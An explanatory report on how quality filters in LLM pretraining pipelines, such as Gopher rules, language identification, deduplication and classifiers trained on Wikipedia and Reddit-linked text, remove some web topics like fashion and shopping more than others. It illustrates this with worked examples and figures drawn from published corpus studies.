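# Which topics web text quality filters remove from language model training data, and whether this skews representation

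## How web pages are filtered into training data

A large language model learns by predicting the next token in existing text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers call the first and longest phase of this training pretraining, and the text they use in it the pretraining corpus. Web pages are usually the largest source of this text. But the web is also full of menus, advertisements, spam and duplicates, so developers discard much of what they collect before training begins. They use programs to do this because people could not read billions of pages. A quality filter is a program that determines which crawled pages enter the corpus, or how often the model is trained on them.

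Tests of page length or vocabulary can remove a much larger share of the pages on one subject than on another, even though the common filters have no rules about subjects such as fashion or history. The resulting corpus then has a different mix of subjects from the crawl.

### From crawl to corpus

An online shop's page for a linen dress has a menu, six photographs, a price, a size table, two sentences of description and a row of related products. It enters the process when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, downloads it. The main source for open training data is Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages run by a non-profit foundation. Common Crawl releases a new archive about once a month, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Each archive is itself a selection, because the crawler cannot visit every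 page. Some companies also run their own crawlers, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, according to the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5. Others combine sources. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from 245 billion raw pages, which the company took from third-party providers and a subset of Common Crawl.

The crawler saves each page as HTML, the code from which a browser builds the visible page. Text extraction strips out the code and tries to separate the main text from menus and footers. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu text and boilerplate in it, so they ran their own extractor on the raw files to build FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Every later step works only on the extracted text. A page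 selling a dress, for example, has lost its photographs by then, and its size table may survive only as a string of numbers.

The next step is language identification, an automatic test of which language a page is in. The usual tool is fastText, a small, fast text classifier that gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for each language. To build an English corpus, developers keep pages above a chosen English score, which Penedo and colleagues set at 0.65. Other developers have used different tools and cutoffs. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.99, the 0.99 being the one Google used, with a different identifier, for its early public corpus C4. The test normally scores the whole page at once, so a listing with an English description and a string of Italian brand names gets a single score for both. Around the same stage, many pipelines also drop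 pages whose web addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites.

The page then goes through a rule-based filter, which applies fixed tests to surface features of the text. The tests check the number of words, their average length, how often lines or phrases repeat, the ratio of symbols to words, and whether common English words such as "the" and "of" appear. Each test has a threshold, and the filter usually removes a page that fails any one of them. Many pipelines use modified versions of the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model in 2021. None of these tests refers to the page's subject, so the dress listing has to meet the same thresholds as a court ruling.

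Deduplication removes repeated text. To remove exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each page and keeps one page per fingerprint. The standard method for near-copies is MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping runs of words and uses a small set of fingerprints to estimate how many runs two pages share. Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words, aimed to catch pages at least 75% alike, and kept one page at random from each group of near-copies. If the shop has nine almost identical pages for nine colours of the dress, eight of them may be removed. Deduplication changes the mix of subjects even though it doesn't measure quality, because a subject whose sites reuse the same template for many pages will shrink.

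Unlike rule-based filters, a classifier filter scores each page with a trained model and keeps the pages with high scores. In the basic version, developers train the model on examples of "good" writing, called the reference text, and a random sample of crawled pages. The model learns which words and word sequences distinguish the two, and gives a new page a high score if it resembles the reference text. In a newer version, a large language model grades a sample of pages and a small classifier learns to predict the grades. In both versions the score depends on the words on the page, so it matters whether terms such as "linen", "hem" and "add to basket" occur often in the text that developers treated as good.

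Document counts from one complete pipeline show the scale of the filtering. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its full process for building the Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of web documents that remained after each step.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
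| After blocklist, rules and English identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The last number is a little over 1% of the first. Much of the loss doesn't matter here, because archives from different months contain many copies of the same page. The order of the steps also varies. Reflection AI removed exact copies before applying any quality test, whereas Ettinger and colleagues applied the rules to the copies as well.

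### Cutoffs and sampling by score

After a classifier scores the pages, the developer decides how to use the scores. A hard cutoff includes one copy of every page above a certain score and excludes every page below it. Sampling by score gives higher-scoring pages a better chance of being included, or more copies in the corpus. According to the survey by Lucy and colleagues, OpenAI sampled pages by score for GPT-3, while the open corpus RedPajama kept pages scoring above 0.25.

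Recent pipelines tend to both discard low-quality text and repeat high-quality text. Ettinger and colleagues describe a curve that relates a page's quality rank to its number of copies. A hard cutoff is a single step on this curve. Their example discards the worst 40% of the text, then increases the number of copies with quality, up to seven for the best 5%. Reflection AI divided its English web text into twenty equal-sized quality tiers, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of the remaining text about twice.

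There is also a smooth version. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, a corpus of two trillion English tokens from the Chinese company Meituan, draw a page with a probability proportional to

xⁿ · σ(k(x − a))

Here x is the page's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The exponent n sets how strongly the sampler favours the top scorers. The function σ is a gate that rises from 0 to 1 as the score passes the value a, and k sets how steeply it rises. If n is zero and k very large, the gate becomes a wall and the formula turns back into a hard cutoff at a. With a smaller k, pages somewhat below a still get in now and then. (The score in this case is itself a blend, 60% quality and 40% a measure of how unlike its neighbours the page is.)

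If pages on a subject tend to get low quality scores, a hard cutoff can remove nearly all of them. Sampling by score may keep a small but varied set, though it can also reduce the subject's share of the data by repeating pages on other subjects.

### Measuring what a topic loses

The removal rate of a topic is the fraction of its pages that a filter discards. On its own it does not tell us whether the topic has lost ground, because the filter discards other pages too. For that we need the topic's share, meaning its pages as a fraction of all pages in the corpus:

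new share = old share × (fraction of the topic kept ÷ fraction of all pages kept)

The amplification factor, the expression in brackets, is the topic's new share divided by its old share. The topic's share has shrunk if the factor is below 1 and grown if it is above 1.

In an invented example, a crawl has one million pages, of which 20,000, or 2.0%, are about fashion. A filter removes half of the fashion pages and 28% of all pages. That leaves 10,000 fashion pages among 720,000, a share of 1.39%, which is 0.69 times the original share (0.50 ÷ 0.72). If the filter had removed half of the fashion pages but 60% of all pages, fashion's share would have risen to 2.5%.

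If a second filter has the same effect and works independently of the first, it removes half of the remaining fashion pages and 28% of all remaining pages. That leaves 5,000 fashion pages among 518,400, a share of 0.96%. The combined factor is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48, so two filters that each look moderate cut the topic's share by more than half. The factors can be multiplied only if the filters are independent. If both reject the same pages, the second has little left to remove and the combined factor stays close to 0.69.

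When developers sample pages by score, the formula uses the average number of copies per original page instead of the fraction kept. Suppose a sampler drops 40% of the pages in every topic, then includes surviving fashion pages 1.5 times on average and surviving pages overall 2.5 times. An original fashion page then appears 0.9 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for pages overall, so the factor is 0.6 even though fashion pages are removed at the same rate as other pages.

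These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff. At a cutoff of zero, every topic has a factor of 1 whatever the classifier prefers, and its preferences show only as the cutoff rises. Lucy and colleagues therefore examine both which pages are removed when a filter drops roughly the lowest-scoring tenth and which remain when it keeps only the highest-scoring tenth. Rule-based filters are just as sensitive to their settings. On one collection of 39.1 billion pages, Li and colleagues kept 32.6% with the usual rules and thresholds. They kept 87.3% after dropping five rules, loosening three and exempting pages on mathematics, science and code from all rules.

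A topic's share of the data also depends on whether it is measured in pages or tokens. In the pool of text that Ettinger and colleagues assembled for Olmo 3, academic PDFs make up about 1% of the documents but about 10% of the tokens, because papers are much longer than web pages. The same thing happens on a smaller scale between web topics. If fashion pages are a quarter as long as the average page, then 2.0% of the pages is only 0.5% of the tokens, and a filter that mostly removes short pages will remove a larger share of the topic's pages than of its tokens. Token share is closer to the text a model trains on, but page counts are a better guide to how many writers and shops have been filtered out.

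A filter's measured effect also depends on the starting corpus, which is rarely the raw crawl. The pages that Lucy and colleagues studied had already scored above 0.5 for English. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares classifier filters on 200 billion tokens, which were left from 1.6 trillion after rules and deduplication. A topic that the rules had already reduced could appear unaffected in such a comparison. Reflection AI's classifier, for example, removed 55% of the tokens that deduplication and rules had left in the general English part of its web data, but that cut was only about 8% of the original English text.

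### Topic and format

A web page's topic is what it is about, and its format is the kind of page it is. A listing for a linen dress and an essay on the history of dress are both about clothing, but their formats differ. The listing is a product page with a price, a few fragments of description and a table, while the essay is continuous prose with paragraphs and an argument.

Wettig and colleagues assign every page one of 24 topics based on its subject matter and, separately, one of 24 formats based on its style, intent and venue. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on that sample labelled the rest. Across the whole corpus, topic and format are nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means they share no information and 1 means each fully determines the other. Some pairs do go together, such as software development and technical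 documentation.

The distinction between topic and format matters because a filter can shrink a topic without responding to it. Suppose the filter in the invented example removes 60% of product pages and 10% of all other pages, whatever their topic. If product pages make up 80% of fashion pages and 36% of the whole crawl, fashion loses half its pages and the crawl loses 28%. These figures and the resulting factor of 0.69 are the same as before, even though this filter is as likely to keep an essay on the history of dress as one on the history of Rome. Distinguishing this filter from one that penalizes the vocabulary of clothing requires sorting pages by format as well as topic.

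Studies also differ in what they label. Lucy and colleagues grouped websites into 50 clusters by the words on their "about" pages, then ran the filters on another page from each site. Their topics therefore reflect the interests a site's owner professes, which may differ from the subject of the filtered page. Li and colleagues use 26 broad themes derived from an advertising classification. Figures for a topic such as "fashion" are therefore not directly comparable between studies.

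### What developers disclose

The companies with the most widely used models publish little about their filters. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat such methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies annually, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has the usual level of detail. It says the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which is too general to show which subjects the filters reduce.

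Reflection AI discloses much more, including how many tokens each filtering step removed. But its text extractor is proprietary and it trained its quality classifier in-house, so readers can't use the report to repeat the filtering on new pages.

Evidence on which topics filters remove comes from open corpora, such as FineWeb and the Olmo 3 data, whose makers release the text and code, and from reproductions, in which researchers rebuild a filter from its published description and run it on pages whose topics they know. Lucy and colleagues reproduced ten filters and language identifiers. A reproduction shows fairly well which pages a type of filter tends to keep. It is weaker evidence of what was removed from a particular commercial model's training data, because the original filter may have used a different cutoff or text extractor. Lucy and colleagues also tested the filters one at a time,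 whereas developers combine them, and one cannot simply multiply the measured effects without knowing how much the filters overlap.

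## Why rule-based filters remove fashion, shopping and food pages

Rule-based filters check features such as length and repetition, yet they discard pages on some subjects more than twice as often as pages on others. The most detailed evidence comes from AboutMe, in which Lucy and colleagues ran DeepMind's Gopher rules on one page from each of 10.3 million websites. The rules removed 47% of the pages from fashion sites and 19% from legal sites.

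### How AboutMe assigned topics

Web pages are rarely labeled by subject or owner, so Lucy and colleagues used the pages where site owners describe themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 for web addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They then ran the filters on one other page, chosen at random, from each site that had a match.

The 50 topic clusters group "about" pages with similar word counts, with extra weight given to words that few other pages use. Each cluster is named after its three most typical words. The fashion cluster is "fashion, women, brand", while furniture and jewelry share a single cluster, "furniture, jewelry, quality". About three quarters of the sites belong to organisations and the rest to individuals.

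The ten filters tested were the Gopher rules, five trained quality models and four language identifiers. Unlike the trained quality models, the Gopher rules have published thresholds, so each topic has a single removal rate under those rules.

### The Gopher rules

According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, much of the web consists of automatically generated text or text written for machines, such as keywords for search engines. DeepMind designed its rules to remove this material with as little bias as possible. Other developers were already filtering web text with classifiers trained on Wikipedia or on pages linked from Reddit, and DeepMind warned that this "could inadvertently erase certain dialects, sociolects and writing styles". In DeepMind's tests, small models trained on the rule-filtered text did better than those trained on the raw text.

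The table lists the tests, and its last column gives the share of AboutMe's pages that fail each one.

| Test | A page passes if | Pages that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has 50 to 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Repetition | it stays within the limits described below | 13.4% |
| Common words | it has at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" | 9.7% |
| Alphabetic words | at least 80% of its words contain a letter | 3.5% |
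| Ellipses | at most 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis | 1.1% |
| Word length | its words average 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |
| Symbols | it has at most one hash sign, or one ellipsis, per ten words | 0.1% |
| Bullets | at most 90% of its lines start with a bullet point | 0.04% |

The repetition test has thirteen limits. Duplicate lines may make up at most 30% of a page's lines and 20% of its characters, and the same limits apply to duplicate paragraphs. The most frequent two-word phrase may account for at most 20% of the characters, the most frequent three-word phrase for 18%, and the most frequent four-word phrase for 16%. For runs of five to ten words, the limits apply to all duplicated text combined, starting at 15% of characters for five-word runs and falling by one percentage point per extra word to 10% for ten-word runs.

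The common-words test checks whether a page contains words such as "the" and "of". *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts web filtering to many languages, explains that the absence of such words can reveal boilerplate, gibberish or a page in the wrong language, though their presence is little evidence of quality. A list of products can also lack these words.

Developers still use these thresholds. *FLUX* (2026) describes a recent pipeline with the same limits for length, word length and alphabetic words.

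### Removal rates by topic

The rules removed about 28% of all AboutMe pages. The table compares selected topics with that figure and shows how often their pages fail the three most consequential tests. A page can fail several tests, so it may be counted in more than one of the last three columns.

| Topic cluster | Removed | Fail length | Fail repetition | Fail common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
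| fashion, women, brand | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| furniture, jewelry, quality | 42% | 32% | 23% | 16% |
| online, store, shopping | 40% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| art, gallery, artist | 35% | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| photography, photographer, images | 35% | 29% | 16% | 14% |
| food, restaurant, cooking | 32% | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| *all pages* | *28%* | *20%* | *13%* | *10%* |
| travel, tours, tour | 22% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
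| blog, like, love | 19% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| law, legal, firm | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

Fashion sites supplied 1.6% of the pages before filtering and legal sites 1.4%. At these removal rates, fashion's share drops to about 1.2% and law's rises to about 1.6%, which corresponds to amplification factors of 0.73 and 1.12. Food's share hardly changes, with a factor of 0.94, because its removal rate is only four points above the average.

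Topics also lose pages for different reasons. Fashion pages do poorly on both length and repetition. Photography pages fail the length test almost as often but are much less repetitive. Online store pages are nearly as repetitive as fashion pages but fail the length test less often than photography pages. Failure rates differ most between topics on the third test, which checks for common words. Fashion pages fail it four times as often as legal pages, whereas they fail the length test two and a half times as often.

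Some pages fail more than one rule, so changing a single rule would help less than readers might expect from the table. If a developer dropped the length test, at least 25% of fashion pages would still fail on repetition, and the change could save at most 22% of fashion pages.

The length test removes many sites but very little text. AboutMe's random pages average about 340 words, and nearly all the pages that fail this test have fewer than 50. The failing pages together can hold at most about 3% of the words in the sample.

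AboutMe's rates are averages over websites, with one page per site. A marketplace with a million product pages counts the same as a photographer's site with twelve, so the effect on a real crawl could be larger or smaller. The study also covers only English pages from sites with an "about" page, and its crawls end in 2023. Some of the pages labeled "fashion" are probably delivery terms or contact forms.

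### A dress listing under the rules

The following invented listing has 40 words, counting each number and price as a word. It is roughly what remains of a product page after text extraction removes the photographs.

```
Linen Midi Dress Sand
£89
Sizes 8 10 12 14 16 18
Relaxed fit
Side pockets
100% linen
Add to basket
You may also like
Linen Midi Dress Olive
£89
Linen Midi Dress Navy
£89
Linen Wrap Dress Sand
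£95
```

Suppose the seller adds a 30-word description: "We cut this dress from washed linen that softens with wear, and the side pockets are deep enough to hold a phone, a set of keys and a small paperback." The table shows the results of applying the rules to both versions. Character counts exclude spaces and punctuation.

| Test | Limit | Listing alone | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | at least 50 words | 40, fails | 70, passes |
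| Common words | at least 2 of the 8 | 1 ("to"), fails | 6, passes |
| Alphabetic words | at least 80% | 72.5%, fails | 84.3%, passes |
| Most frequent three-word phrase | at most 18% of characters | 26.9%, fails | 15.3%, passes |
| Most frequent two-word phrase | at most 20% of characters | 17.3%, passes | 9.9%, passes |
| Duplicate lines | at most 30% | 21%, passes | 20%, passes |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 3.9, passes | 3.9, passes |

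Neither version has hash signs, ellipses or bullet points, and neither repeats a run of four or more words, so both pass the remaining tests. The listing alone fails four tests, and one failure would be enough to remove it. Adding one ordinary sentence makes the page pass every test, even though the subject, the dress and the price are unchanged.

The page fails the repetition test because "Linen Midi Dress" appears three times, as the shop recommends the same dress in other colours. Three mentions would be far below the limit in a long article. Short pages are more likely to fail because each repeated phrase makes up a larger share of the text.

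Other pipelines add tests that shop pages are more likely to fail. Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of the same crawl on more than 50 statistics to find features that distinguished them. One of the resulting rules removes pages on which 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation. That rule alone removed about 10% of the tokens in their test. The listing fails it because none of its 14 lines ends in punctuation. With the description added, one line in 15 does, or 6.7%, so the page still fails.

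In the Olmo 3 pipeline, Ettinger and colleagues first delete lines with too many digits and lines with phrases such as "items in cart". They then discard pages that have little text left, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages on which at least a fifth of the sentences look suspect. A sentence can look suspect because it contains many capitalised words, for instance, as product names often do.

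### Pictures, product names and English scores

Lucy and colleagues read random pages from the heavily filtered clusters and found many lists of product names and specifications. The original pages probably relied on pictures. For example, a gallery's page might show thirty paintings, each with a title, a date and a size in centimetres. Text extraction drops the images, where the owner put the effort, and leaves a short list of titles and numbers, so the page counts as nearly empty under the length test.

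A model trained on the text extracted from a dress listing would learn a price and some sizes, but nothing about how the dress looks. Much of the information about visual subjects is therefore lost during text extraction, before any rule applies. The rules then remove the captions and short descriptions that were left.

Language identification affects many of the same topics. fastText scores a page by its words and short sequences of letters, and a string of brand names, colours and sizes contains little that is typical of English. When Lucy and colleagues removed the 10% of pages with the lowest fastText scores, they lost 21% of fashion pages, 20% of online-store pages and 17% of furniture and jewellery pages. The cutoff was 0.68, close to the 0.65 that Penedo and colleagues and other developers use, so a standard English filter probably has a similar effect.

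The result does not depend on one tool, since the four language identifiers ranked the topics in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.87. Names are one cause, as Lucy and colleagues saw the tools mislabel English text that contained the names of products, people or places outside English-speaking countries. Other pages actually mixed languages. The study probably understates how many product pages an English test removes from a full crawl, because it had already excluded pages scoring 0.5 or less.

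Photography is a partial exception. fastText placed 19% of photography pages in its highest-scoring tenth, although CLD3, another language identifier, placed 14% in its lowest. A page can have too few words for the Gopher rules and still be recognisably English, so the Gopher rules and language identification do not always remove the same pages.

### Other crawls and looser rules

Overall removal rates vary widely between studies, so AboutMe's figures are a poor guide to how much another corpus loses. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, rules removed 76% of the pages in the raw crawl. Length tests removed 40% of the crawl, symbol tests 22% and repetition tests 13%. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that the Gopher rules removed about 20% of one Portuguese collection, while part of the rule set from Google's C4 corpus removed about 43% of the same collection. AboutMe's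 28% is at the low end, probably because sites with an "about" page are better maintained than typical crawled sites.

None of these other figures is broken down by topic. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 topics, but only after rule-based filtering and deduplication, so their topic counts cannot show what the rules removed.

Li and colleagues measured topics before and after applying rules for CuraWeb, but only for the loosened rules, which kept 87.3% of pages instead of 32.6%. They loosened the rules mainly to accommodate science. Formulas contain many "words" without letters, so they lowered the required share of words with letters from 80% to 26%. They also reduced the minimum length from 50 words to 25, allowed almost four times as many symbols per word, and removed the limits on bullet points and ellipses. They kept the repetition limits and the common-words test, so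 the dress listing would now pass the length and letter rules but still be removed.

Li and colleagues found that these looser Gopher rules removed pages fairly evenly across topics, so the topic mixture barely changed. No broad topic shrank much, and categories such as shopping and arts lost between 0.2% and 0.7%. A separate classifier for templated pages, which they ran at the same stage, mostly removed advertising.

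This is good evidence that a developer can use rules without much reducing the share of shopping pages. It does not contradict AboutMe, because Li and colleagues report no topic shares for the usual rules. Those rules would have removed two thirds of the same collection, and a cut that large could change the mix of topics far more. It would be useful to compare these results with topic shares under the usual rules, and the pages and topic labels already exist.

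### Technical pages fail the same rules

If the rules remove pages because of their form, they should also remove pages that have nothing to do with shopping but contain little ordinary prose. Reflection AI found this in the data for its Beam model. The company had set aside web pages on mathematics, code and other technical subjects and cleaned them with rules made for each group. It then found that the standard Gopher rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each finished collection, or about 1.8 trillion in total. That is 13% of all the unique text in Beam's training data.

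The figure probably overstates what happens in other pipelines. Reflection AI's text extractor preserves formulas and code that other extractors often damage or drop, and pages with more symbols are more likely to fail the filters. AboutMe used a different extractor and found less extreme losses, between 22% and 32% of pages in its clusters for software and university research. But those pages were drawn at random from each site, so they could be a company's news item or a department's staff list, and even a page from a software site may contain no code.

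To write its own rules, Reflection AI had a language model grade thousands of sample pages in each group from 0 to 4. It then compared possible rules by a measure it calls filter efficiency:

efficiency = (average grade of kept text − average grade of all text) ÷ fraction of tokens removed

If a rule removes a fifth of the tokens and raises the average grade from 2.0 to 2.3, its efficiency is 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. Deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero, because it isn't expected to change the average grade. The team listed the most efficient rules, read some of the pages each would remove, and applied one. They repeated this until further rules gained too little.

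The resulting rules removed 15% of the tokens in the science and engineering group, 18% in code and 45% in mathematics. They removed 68% in the general English group, which held everything left after Reflection AI separated out the technical pages. That group would include fashion, shopping and food pages along with most of the spam, and the company does not say how the loss was divided among them. The higher rate could simply mean that the general group contained more rubbish.

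A page of equations and a dress listing differ in subject, but both lack running prose. The only vocabulary in the Gopher rules is eight common words, so a page's subject can hardly affect the result directly. AboutMe offers some evidence that form matters within topics too. Organisations' pages were more likely to fail than individuals' pages on the same topic, and they were also shorter and more repetitive, with fewer of the common words. But Lucy and colleagues did not label the format of each page, so their data cannot show how often the rules keep an essay on the history of dress, or how much of fashion's 47% comes from product pages.

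Developers have mostly corrected the rules for technical subjects. CuraWeb's rules exempt technical pages completely. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a narrower exemption. Pages that a classifier recognises as mathematics or code skip some tests, including one for words without letters, but they must still have at least 50 words and pass limits on repetition. Neither exemption covers the dress listing.

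Another approach is to exempt pages with high quality scores from the rules. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that standard rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that a classifier for educational text had rated highly. Its pipeline now applies the rules only to text with lower ratings. A page that scores well is no longer removed for an unusual layout, but a shop's page with a low score still has to pass every rule.

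*GneissWeb* (2025) removes pages whose text breaks into unusually many or unusually few tokens per character, but its limits are more lenient for a chosen group of subject categories than for all others. A page in one of these categories can therefore stay in the corpus with text that would disqualify a page on another subject.

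## Why classifiers modelled on Wikipedia and Reddit links keep news, research and music

A page that passes the rules may still be removed at the next stage by a classifier that scores its words. Several later classifiers followed the one OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020, which used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked by Reddit users as its reference text. With a strict cutoff, filters of this type keep news, research, film and music pages at two to three times the average rate. They most often remove pages about homes, real estate and cleaning services, even though most pages on these subjects pass the Gopher rules. These differences arise because the score partly measures how much more common a topic is in the reference text than in the crawl.

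### How the GPT-3 filter works

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the filter in an appendix. The examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The examples of ordinary text came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

The classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, so word order makes no difference. Training gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word suggests the reference text and negative if it suggests the crawl. To score a page, the program adds up the weights of its words, counting repeats, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To save memory, it groups words into buckets, so some unrelated words share a weight.

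Brown and colleagues sampled pages by score instead of setting a cutoff. For each page, the program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the score. The chance of keeping a page works out as

(2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 always stays in. The chance of staying in falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. The exponent of 9 let in mostly high-scoring pages, along with a few unlike the reference text. Brown and colleagues report that this sampling improved the model's predictions on a range of text samples that differed from its training data.

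### The topic term in the score

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of reference and crawl pages and learns to separate them as well as possible. Its score for a page is then, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*,

score = P_ref ÷ (P_ref + P_crawl)

Here P_ref is the probability of drawing that page from the source of the reference text, and P_crawl is the probability of drawing it from the crawl. Dividing the score by 1 minus the score gives the odds that the page is reference text:

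score ÷ (1 − score) = P_ref ÷ P_crawl

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, sample pages in proportion to this ratio. Their main method estimates both probabilities from the frequencies of words and word pairs in each source. With single words, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over the words on the page:

log(P_ref ÷ P_crawl) = sum of [count of word × log(word's frequency in reference text ÷ its frequency in crawl)]

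If "parliament" is ten times as frequent in the reference text as in the crawl, each use of the word adds 2.3 to the sum, while each use of "basket" subtracts 2.3 if that word is a tenth as frequent. A logistic regression on word counts also adds up a weight for each use of a word, but training adjusts the weights for words that tend to occur together.

Now suppose that every page has exactly one topic. The probability of drawing a page is the topic's share of the source, multiplied by the probability of drawing that page from the source's pages on the topic. The log ratio therefore splits into two terms:

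log(P_ref ÷ P_crawl) = log(topic's share of reference text ÷ topic's share of crawl) + log(P_ref within topic ÷ P_crawl within topic)

The first term, the topic term, is the same for every page on a topic. The within-topic term is higher when a page looks more like the reference text's pages on that topic than like the crawl's. Good writing can raise it, but so can length, tone or format.

In an invented example, news makes up 30% of the reference text and 1.5% of the crawl, while fashion makes up 0.5% of the reference text and 2% of the crawl. The table compares two equally well written pages, for which the within-topic term is zero.

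| | News page | Fashion page |
|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of reference text | 30% | 0.5% |
| Topic's share of crawl | 1.5% | 2% |
| Odds of being reference text | 20 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chance of staying in under GPT-3's formula | 66% | 0.5% |

The news page's odds are 80 times the fashion page's (20 ÷ 0.25), and GPT-3's formula makes it about 130 times as likely to be kept. To match the news page's odds, the fashion page would have to be 80 times as likely among the reference text's fashion pages as among the crawl's. This gap arises without topic labels, because words such as "minister" are more common in the reference text and words such as "hem" are more common in the crawl.

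A topic gains share only if it makes up more of the reference text than of the crawl. A topic that makes up 5% of the reference text and 10% of the crawl (a ratio of 0.5) therefore loses share to one that makes up 1% of the reference text and 0.5% of the crawl (a ratio of 2). As a result, the filtered corpus may not resemble the reference text. In some experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, models trained on only the highest-scoring pages predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. None of their reference sets was Wikipedia, however, so the effect might be larger or smaller for GPT-3-style filters.

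### Topics kept and removed in AboutMe

For AboutMe, Lucy and colleagues trained four classifiers with the same code and Common Crawl sample, changing only the reference text. The first used Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as GPT-3's filter did. The second used only Reddit-linked pages, like the filter for the Pile, an early open corpus. The third used web pages that Wikipedia cites as sources, as Meta did for its first LLaMA model, and the fourth used Wikipedia's own articles.

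In the strict scenario, each filter keeps its highest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter unaffected by topic would keep 10% of the pages on every topic. The table shows the share of each topic's pages that the four classifiers kept, with a dash where a topic was not among the ten that a classifier kept at the highest rates.

| Topic cluster | Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Reddit links | Pages Wikipedia cites | Wikipedia articles |
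|---|---|---|---|---|
| news, media | 27% | 32% | 28% | 17% |
| film, production | 24% | 16% | 23% | 25% |
| writing, books | 24% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| research, university | 22% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| music, band | 21% | – | 23% | 21% |
| software, data | 17% | 20% | – | – |
| art, gallery | 16% | – | – | 21% |

With Reddit links as the reference text, news grew from 1.4% of the pages to 4.5%, about 3.2 times its original share. This fits what Reddit users link to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that the five largest sources in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText, were the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. OpenWebText drew 75% of its pages from 1% of its web domains.

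News gains much less when the reference text is Wikipedia alone. Research and film then rank highest, and art galleries, which lose many pages to the Gopher rules, are kept twice as often as chance would predict. Lucy and colleagues point out that Wikipedia covers science and entertainment well. Software does best with Reddit links. Only the reference text differed between the four classifiers, so these shifts are good evidence for the topic term.

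In the mild scenario, each filter removes only the 10% of pages it scores lowest, so the figure expected by chance is again 10% for every topic. A dash here means that the topic is not among the ten that the classifier removes most.

| Topic cluster | Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Reddit links | Pages Wikipedia cites | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home, homes | 21% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
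| estate, real | 18% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| service, cleaning | 18% | – | 18% | 22% |
| blog, like | 16% | 16% | 21% | – |
| insurance, care | 16% | – | – | 16% |
| furniture, jewelry | 14% | 17% | 20% | – |
| fashion, women | 12% | 17% | 19% | – |

A cut this mild hardly changes the mix of topics. Of the three classifiers for which fashion is listed, two reduce its share from 1.6% to 1.5%, and the GPT-3 type leaves it at 1.6%. Lucy and colleagues tabulate the topics kept most often under the strict cut and those removed most often under the mild one, so their tables do not show how few fashion pages would survive a strict cut.

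The GPT-3 type of classifier and the Gopher rules remove partly different kinds of business pages. The Gopher rules removed fashion pages at a higher rate than any other topic, but the classifier removes them only slightly more often than chance. Insurance and cleaning pages tend to pass the rules, probably because they contain ordinary sentences, but the classifier gives them low scores. A paragraph about boiler repairs may be clear and correct and still score low, because similar paragraphs are common in the crawl and rare in Wikipedia.

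AboutMe also tests the effect of vocabulary more directly. Lucy and colleagues identified the occupations and other roles that site owners gave themselves, and the words most typical of each. Pages with more of these words scored even higher in roles that scored well on average, but no higher, or lower still, in roles that scored badly. An estate agent's page is therefore unlikely to make up for its low-scoring subject by using more property terms.

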